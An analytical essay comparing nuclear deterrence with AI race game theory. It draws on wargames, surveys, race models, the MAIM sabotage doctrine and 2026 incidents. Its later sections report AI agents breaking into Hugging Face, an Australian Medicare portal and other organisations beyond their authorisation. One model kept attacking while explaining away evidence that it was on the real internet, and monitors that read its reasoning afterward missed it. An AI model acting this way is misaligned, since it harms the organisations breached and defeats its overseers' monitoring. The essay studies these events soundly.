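In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller disputed the common belief that terror of the bomb had prevented another world war. He argued that major war among developed countries was already going out of fashion, as duelling and slavery had. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with what they had gained in 1945, and both remembered the destruction of the Second World War. Mueller thought a repeat of that war was frightening enough without nuclear weapons, and wrote that a jump from a fifth-floor window deters people about as well as one from the fiftieth floor.

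If Mueller is right, the long peace is weak evidence that nuclear danger restrains leaders, because they had no wish to fight a major war anyway. Robert Jervis, who thought nobody could meaningfully win a nuclear war, replied that leaders in earlier wars could hope to win before the damage became unbearable. History supports Jervis, because people knew by 1939 what a world war was like, and another still began. Mueller replies that it took Hitler to start it, but a leader like Hitler could come to power again, so this is a weak reason to consider nuclear weapons irrelevant. Mueller's thesis also doesn't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where it was already fighting.

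### Wargames with officials and with language models

Between 1958 and 1972, senior American officials played wargames that simulated international crises, then discussed their decisions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the declassified records to find out why players decided against nuclear attacks. Fear of retaliation was one reason, but players also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

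Reviewing the study in *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) reports that players mentioned retaliation in twelve of the 26 games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in only two or three, and precedent in one. Retaliation was the only reason given in five games and practicality in one, whereas reputation, ethics and precedent always came up alongside another reason.

Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons and worried about escalation, but Pauly recorded only deterrence. The published scenario descriptions are also very short. One says little more than that there was a crisis in Poland, so readers cannot tell whether a nuclear attack would have made sense. In another game, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, but the players still could not see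 how the weapons would deter further attacks.

The wargames are evidence against a strong taboo among officials, but they also complicate the argument from self-interest. The players were in no danger themselves, and they talked about retaliation because it would be a disaster for the country they were pretending to lead. Deterrence can therefore influence decisions without fear of death, although the players may have been guessing what a frightened president would do.

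In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program had a small chance of replacing a choice with a more aggressive one.

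At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

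One explanation Payne offers is that the models lack human fear. Another is that people might behave the same way under enough pressure, a possibility not yet tested in the short history of nuclear weapons.

The results are weak evidence for the first explanation because the games had no comparison group of players with a life to lose. Fear also cannot explain why GPT-5.2, which never had a life to lose, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The officials in Pauly's games were in no danger either, yet they mostly refused to use nuclear weapons. The instructions may explain more than the lack of fear does. In some games, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, or was given a leader with an appetite for risk. Language models also learn from human writing, including work by Cold War strategists who thought tactical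 nuclear weapons were usable.

### What the public says it would accept

Surveys suggest that many Americans do not share the nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) had several hundred Americans read invented news stories about a terrorist nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it mainly by its military usefulness.

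Slovic and colleagues adapted their Iran scenario from Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In 2015, Sagan and Valentino asked 780 Americans to choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers and a nuclear strike on a city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent preferred it when it would kill 2 million. According to Stanford News (2017), 60 percent would approve of the larger strike. War on the Rocks notes that people would back the president's decision to attack even if it was not their first choice.

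Later experiments found similar attitudes but very different levels of support. In the main comparison by Slovic and colleagues, only about 30 percent of participants supported a nuclear attack. Surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found 37 to 54 percent support for nuclear attacks. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. None of the targets in those surveys had nuclear weapons.

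Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable* raises a related problem with strategists' scenarios, in which countries often cross the nuclear threshold although none has done so since 1945. It argues that scenarios should include the political obstacles leaders face in real crises.

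The surveys are a poor guide to what a president would do. Ludvik reports that officials in the wargames were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s. But the surveys weaken the idea that American voters would reliably punish a president for using nuclear weapons. Nixon faced protesters who were already in the streets, but in another war the public might support a nuclear attack.

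### Mao and leaders who expect to be killed

Some leaders have spoken as if mass death did not trouble them. In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong told communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people, but that the survivors would live under socialism. China had no nuclear weapons yet, so Mao had good reason to sound unafraid.

Mao was more careful in practice. In 1958 he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships in the Taiwan Strait, and he later cut the shelling to every other day. After testing its first bomb in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and built only a small arsenal. When Chinese leaders feared a Soviet attack in October 1969, Mao left Beijing for Wuhan. He evidently wanted to live, but the indifference to other people's lives in his 1957 speech may have been real, since his policies had caused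 a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people.

Mao wanted to survive, but he still took large risks. He sent troops to fight the United States in Korea when China could not have retaliated against a nuclear attack, and most historians think Chinese troops started the first border clash with the Soviet Union in March 1969. But unlike Castro in 1962, he did not urge an ally to launch a nuclear attack.

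Research on what happens to leaders after they lose power helps explain why danger makes some of them careful and others reckless. A leader who loses an election usually retires, but one who is overthrown in a coup or revolt often ends up dead, in prison or in exile. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, which begin in 1919, leaders at risk of violent removal tended to start more conflicts, but those who risked only a normal loss of office did not.

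In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans asked why governments keep fighting wars they are losing. Germany's rulers in the First World War expected that even a modest defeat would bring a revolution in which they would lose power and perhaps their lives. A leader who expects to die after either a modest or a total defeat might count both as a personal loss of 100, and victory as zero. Making peace on poor terms means a loss of 100, while fighting on with a 5 percent chance of victory means an expected loss of 95. The leader does better by fighting on, although the country may do much worse. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev had a good chance of staying alive, and even of staying in office, if they compromised.

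## Whether a shared catastrophe deters an AI race

A leader who decides against a nuclear attack will probably stay alive, because an enemy that is just as vulnerable has little reason to strike first. An AI developer who decides against building a dangerous system could still die with everyone else if a rival builds it and loses control of it. If the rival keeps control, the cautious developer survives but loses the race.

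The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, on another difference between nuclear deterrence and an AI race. Ash argues that a country under nuclear attack can still retaliate, but one that holds back from building AGI and loses the race cannot build its own in response.

### The cancellation effect

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models AI development as a preemption race, in which moving first wins most of the prize and each side therefore fears waiting. Two rivals can each deploy an AGI system. Let *p* be the chance that the system stays under control, *V* the prize for deploying it first, *I* the cost of building it, and *D* the loss to each side if control fails. The developer who comes second gets none of the prize but suffers the full catastrophe. The expected values are:

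- deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose an AI system costs 5 to build and has a 0.8 chance of success, which earns the first developer to deploy it a prize of 100. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe in which both developers lose 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 5 = −125, and coming second is worth −200. Each developer expects a loss either way but a smaller one by going first, so both race. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the values are −1,925 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 75. A nuclear attacker facing the same odds would also expect −125 from attacking, but could get zero by waiting.

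Deploying first beats coming second once the prize exceeds 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. It beats nobody building the system only if the prize exceeds (5 + 200) / 0.8 = 256.25. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where developers race even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe raises the upper threshold but does not change the lower one. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the region stretches from 6.25 to about 2,506.

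Tan's proof that this region exists contains a small error. It includes the prize in the condition for existence, although neither threshold depends on the prize. That condition actually determines whether a given prize is below the upper threshold. The result still holds, because when second place receives nothing, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible and causes any loss.

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten developers into cooperating, though many people expect it to, as Bob does in the dialogue about superintelligence. A disaster might persuade developers that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* does not affect the comparison between going first and coming second.

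### When the rival might hold back too

Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the other developer does. Tan's equations leave out the possibility that if one developer waits, the rival might wait too, in which case nobody builds the system and both get zero. If the chance of this is *c*, then waiting is worth −200(1 − *c*), using invented numbers again. That is better than the −125 from going ahead if *c* is above 0.375. If the catastrophe costs 10,000, waiting is better once *c* is above 0.0375. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, because a larger one makes waiting better at a lower *c*, which is consistent with the argument from self-interest.

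If the rival is certain to hold back, deciding whether to race is like deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Leaving aside the cost of building the system, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* finds that racing makes sense only if the chance of success exceeds *D* / (*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. The threshold is the same for a first strike by a leader who does not fear being attacked. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make restraint worthwhile, whereas Ash had said that mutual restraint could work only if the chance was "well north of 50%".

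Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes for the stag only if confident that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same situation a "trust dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will hold back.

A lot depends on how likely a rival is to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country's own behaviour affects this. If it races, its rival may conclude that it has to race too, or wrongly decide that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. In 2025 they did not think the United States and China were in a race to AGI,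 because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

In October 2026, the two returned to the subject with another co-author in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They still judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although the Trump administration has declared that it will win the race. If they are right, *c* may be well above zero for the two governments. It could be much lower for companies, because with several competitors *c* is the chance that all of them hold back.

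Tan accepts that monitoring could help, because a developer that can verify its rival is years from a working system has no need to hurry. But monitoring may do harm near the end of a race, when a developer that sees a rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system rather than lose.

### Models in which restraint is stable

In two other models of the race, a bad enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable, because a country's best choice can depend on whether its rival is careful. In the simpler model, from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI and that both face the danger if either accelerates.

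Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If both countries go at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains 30. If the expected harm from the danger is below 30, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too.

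But mutual acceleration also remains stable, however great the danger. A country whose rival is accelerating faces the danger either way, but can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too. This is the cancellation effect again, in the only situation Tan considers. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his own model describes a race already under way.

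Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Caution is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development earns good returns in the meantime, though those returns count for less as AGI gets closer. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but the threat is useless if a country can't tell what the other is doing.

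Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which removes all risk from its own system, or races, which is faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, whatever they expect the other to do.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
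- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to catch up.
- **Preemption:** both states race.

The formulas in their appendix show how bad a catastrophe has to be for states to pause. The table gives the results for two evenly matched states, with the harm from a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Conditions | Mutual pause becomes stable above | Each state pauses whatever the other does above |
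|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30 percent smaller, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in the Trust world between the two figures in each row. Subversion occurs only when there is a large gap between the states. If the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning at equal pace and the other conditions match the first row, subversion occurs when a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.

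By these figures, anyone who thinks extinction would be at least ten times as bad as winning would be good should pause alone. But this result assumes that a state that pauses can still get to superintelligence first. Under the conditions in the first row, it has an 18 percent chance of doing so against an evenly matched rival that keeps racing, and its system would be perfectly safe. Pausing therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. A state that actually stopped work could not get there first, so it could reduce the risk only by influencing its rival.

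The 15 percent risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is about 5 percent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome, depending on the question's wording. An earlier survey put the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Roussel and colleagues do not calculate the 15 percent from these figures, which estimate the risk from AI in general rather than the difference in risk between racing and pausing.

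Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more realistic because governments increasingly recognise the danger. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's model gives good reason to think a moratorium could serve a state's interests, but it doesn't establish that governments see it that way.

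### Developers who think they are safer than their rivals

So far both developers have had the same chance of keeping control. Tan also considers a developer that believes its system would be safer than the rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium. It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of keeping control.

Suppose a developer gives itself an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival 70 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, and the advantage of going first rises from 75 to 175. If the loss is 10,000, the premium is 1,000. This developer would race even if the prize were worthless, and the more it feared the catastrophe, the more eager it would be to go first. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, though at most one of them can be right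 that his company is the safest.

The saviour premium also makes waiting harder to justify when the rival might hold back. The table uses the same invented numbers as before to show how likely the rival must be to hold back before waiting is the better choice. In the second row, losing to a rival's successful system is worse by a further 100, because the winner uses it to dominate the loser.

| Developer's belief | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 10,000 |
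|---|---|---|
| Both equally safe, loser gets nothing | 37.5% | 3.75% |
| Both equally safe, loser is dominated | 55% | 7.5% |
| Rival less safe (70% against 80%), loser gets nothing | 58% | 36% |

A worse catastrophe lowers the figure in every row, but the figure in the last row never falls below a third, because a worse catastrophe also makes the rival's supposed carelessness more frightening. Distrust of a rival's competence can therefore undo much of the caution that a shared danger would otherwise produce.

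### Whether extinction is the worst outcome

All these models assume that developers badly want to avoid a catastrophe. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, doubts that every developer does. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he calls nuclear war an "omni-lose-lose outcome", which every leader has the same reason to prevent. He argues that the head of an AI company might find extinction "not so bad" because they had built the "digital God" that replaced humanity.

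The catastrophe would then no longer cancel out in Tan's model. If a developer counted extinction by its own system as a loss of 900 and extinction by a rival's as a loss of 1,000, the advantage of going first would rise from 75 to 95.

Harris's evidence is mostly second-hand. A friend who had interviewed senior people in the industry told him that they expect to die either way and would "prefer to light it and see what happens". Harris has also heard that an unnamed co-founder of a leading company would accept a 20 percent chance of everyone dying for an 80 percent chance of utopia. The host, Steven Bartlett, had heard almost the same story from a friend, but both accounts may describe the same conversation. Harris also cites Musk's public remark that if things went wrong he would rather be there to see it, which does not show that Musk would be content with extinction.

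Even if the co-founder said what Harris reports, he may still think extinction is the worst possible outcome. He should accept those odds if he thinks utopia would be more than a quarter as good as extinction would be bad. Narrow self-interest can lead to the same choice because, as Harris notes, some builders hope that AI will let them live forever. A developer with 40 years left who cares only about living longer would accept a 20 percent risk of immediate death if success promised more than ten extra years. This is a more serious problem for the argument from self-interest than the digital God because it requires only an ordinary wish to live, and no president could expect to live longer by launching a nuclear attack.

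Harris also finds the usual case for racing contradictory. He says people agree that AI is uncontrollable and then worry that China will build AI it can control. He has a point if control is nearly hopeless. But with a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, going first beats coming second as long as the chance of success is above 5 percent, so a developer can be very pessimistic and still race.

### Penalties that fall only on the racer

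A penalty that falls only on the developer who deploys first does not cancel out. Tan therefore suggests making developers deposit money before deployment, since nobody could collect a fine after an extinction. In his formula, they lose the deposit only if the system fails, so with the numbers used above it would have to exceed 375, almost four times the prize. In his text, however, they lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system fails, so a deposit above 75 would be enough.

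Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. With the same numbers, the advantage of going first disappears only if the loser receives about 47 percent of the prize. Both remedies need an authority that can enforce them, and no such authority exists over the United States and China.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a penalty that rivals could impose themselves. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through superintelligence would have strong reason to sabotage the project. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every major power expects this, none should try for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction, though it works by prevention rather than retaliation. It relies on governments' fear of being dominated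 as well as their fear of losing control of AI, so it could work even if company leaders were reckless.

The penalty may be too small to deter a state, because the state would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, reports this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND.

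In the same invented example, a developer that is 95 percent confident of keeping control expects to gain 40 by racing while its rival holds back. If it would lose only the 5 it had invested when sabotaged, sabotage would have to succeed at least 89 percent of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a developer determined to race, because the developer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions.

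Critics also doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. It adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident on both points. They argue that most AI companies have such poor security that powerful states can obtain their information, and that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily moved underground for protection from conventional attack.

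These arguments are strongest for the near future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms, better chips and training across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. MAIM could then delay dangerous systems but not prevent them. Its defenders largely accept this, since they present MAIM as a way to gain some years to negotiate something more stable.

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, a point beyond which a state will act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that a threat can deter without a precise line. For example, no country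 has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, even though nobody knows the exact threshold.

Crossing their line is harder to see than a missile launch, because research can be automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the process may already be in an early stage, because AI systems play a crucial part in AI engineering. Each side could honestly believe it had not crossed the line while its rival believed it had.

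The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state might fire them at a data centre, wrongly believing that a dangerous model was being trained there. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, because frightened states would attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine. Inspections and agreed steps of escalation would at least make the attacks less likely to come as a surprise.

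The temptation to race probably exists even when both sides would share the catastrophe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single contest between the United States and China and finds that each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Mutual sabotage may slow both countries down, but neither holds back out of fear of its own technology. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model also includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

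## Attribution, number of actors and vivid danger in AI development

Models of an AI race usually have two developers, who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. In reality there are more than two, and informed people disagree about whether the danger exists. Real developers also know less than the ones in these models. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own AI agents, systems that work through long tasks without supervision, had broken into another company.

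### How long it took to trace the 2026 incidents

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. On 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk that OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI first asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face login details it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, which was how OpenAI learned who the attackers were.

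An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but that breach took much longer to become public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government then disclosed the breach, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*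 (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. In August Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

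| Systems entered | Date of entry | Who noticed | Developer traced it | Victim learned who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | About 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20–21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Claude models) | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July |
| Fourth case (Claude model) | January | Anthropic | August | By September |

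After the first Soviet nuclear test, American scientists had debris to analyse within days. The Australian government did not learn of an intrusion into its system for almost twelve weeks, and it learned only because OpenAI sent an email. Anthropic could at first reach two of the three organisations in the third row, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face detected its attackers but could not tell whose they were.

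A developer's records are in one respect much better evidence than fallout, because they show each step an agent took. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. But the developer keeps those records and usually decides whether to search them. One further case was disclosed by an outsider, the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

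Anthropic also had trouble establishing why its incidents happened. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised this account, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed one episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

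### What blame can deter

Attribution makes developers more careful if they expect to be penalized for accidents traced to them. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a developer 10 but creates a 1 percent chance of an accident, with a penalty of 2,000 if the accident is traced to the developer. If investigators trace nine accidents in ten, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 18, and the precaution is worth taking. If they trace only four in ten, the expected penalty is 8, and the developer does better by skipping the precaution.

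If an AI accident kills everyone, the expected penalty is zero, because nobody is left to investigate or collect. The argument from self-interest depends on the developer dying too, but a careful developer would die just as surely in a rival's accident. Nuclear retaliation threatens whoever attacks, so it gives each government a reason not to attack. Extinction would fall on everyone regardless of who caused it, so it can cancel out when a developer compares racing with coming second.

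Blame can therefore work only through accidents that people survive, and the Medicare breach suggests that it can have some effect in those cases. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, even though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The government also set up a taskforce and gained a new argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

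Tracing an attack becomes harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer has no record of what they do with it. Users can sometimes also remove the safeguards of these open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Investigators might recognise the model used in an attack, but this would not identify the person running it, just as the isotopes in bomb debris would not show who had stolen the bomb. Open models can also help investigators. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the logs of the attack on it after Anthropic's models refused, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026).

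Slow, widespread harm may have no identifiable culprit. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, gives the examples of disinformation that spreads distrust and social media algorithms that increase polarisation. Many companies contribute to such harms, along with politicians and millions of users, so no company can expect to bear more than a small part of the blame.

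Outside investigators and better monitoring could improve attribution. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine its transcripts and question its employees. Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, they also classified the model's surroundings as simulated. A law could require developers to search their records and report what they find, but it would do little about a downloaded model running on a user's own machines.

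### How many developers there are

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models in the United States. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind the leaders and publish the weights of many of their models. The total of nine developers matches the number of nuclear-armed states only by coincidence, since a slightly lower bar for inclusion would add ByteDance in China and Mistral in France, among others.

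The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed small partly because the materials are hard to make. A simple bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes industrial plants that satellites and inspectors have a fair chance of finding, and a second bomb needs the same amount again.

Anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it for almost nothing, because it is a file, but training one is much harder. The most advanced chips come largely from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and a company has to spend billions of dollars before it knows how good its model will be. These requirements keep the number of frontier developers small, and may reduce it further if each generation of models costs more than the last.

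They do much less to keep others from reaching the same level later. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fivefold every year. A model that takes $1 billion to train today would take $40 million in two years, which hundreds of companies could afford. Followers can save more by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anyone who downloads an open model doesn't have to train anything, and Perrigo reports a widespread view that open models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones.

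The number of actors therefore depends on where the danger begins. If only the most powerful system in the world could escape control, the caution of a few companies might be enough. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, every developer eventually reaches it, followed by the users of open models. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) imagines an angry teenager in 2029 who decides that humanity does not deserve to live and uses a Chinese model without safeguards to help start a pandemic. The model is not at the very frontier in 2029 but is far better than any from 2027. The teenager lacks the wish to survive that might have restrained the developers.

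A nuclear war also requires two hostile states, whereas a loss of control requires only one careless developer. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 73 percent with three developers and 39 percent with nine. In practice the chances are linked, because developers watch each other. Care can spread from one company to another, as when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed an attack, but haste can spread too.

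A few strong companies may be safer than many weak ones for another reason. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that leading companies can take burdensome precautions, such as extra monitoring or a delay, only while they have a lead. If they paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect its content. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the leaders would use their lead to improve safety.

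Governments could narrow the group of actors by restricting chips or banning open weights. A ban on open weights would meet strong resistance. Within days of the Hugging Face news, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

### No AI Hiroshima

By 1946 anyone could see photographs of what one bomb had done to a city, but the AI incidents of 2026 left almost nothing to photograph. Anthropic reported in July that in the worst of its first three cases, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 computers installed a malicious program before an automatic check removed it from the internet after about an hour. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, which Perrigo calls the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had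 long worried about.

Some people have tried to make the danger vivid with a film. In the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026), a director who is about to become a father asks people who work on AI whether this is a good time to have a child. The first people he meets describe what could go wrong, and he is overwhelmed. His wife tells him to find hope, so he talks to optimists, who think the greater risk is going too slowly and leaving diseases uncured. The third part is about the race between companies. Tristan Harris, who helped bring the film about, told the podcast Making Sense in April 2026 that it was inspired by *The Day After*. He thinks people will either go through "a Chernobyl", a disaster that forces them to act, or have enough foresight to act before one.

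*The Day After*, Harris's model for *The AI Doc*, is a weaker precedent than he thinks. He repeated the myth that a White House note credited it with a part in the Reykjavik summit. His better argument is that such a film can create common knowledge, so that people know others have seen the danger too. A company or government that would slow down only if others did might need that knowledge. Harris concedes, however, that *The AI Doc* only partly creates it.

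Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic finally alarmed the public. His post about leaving had 170 million views within a week, according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Coxon appeared on national television, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI's risks, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. A few months earlier, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the whole crowd at a San Francisco protest would have fitted into two train carriages.

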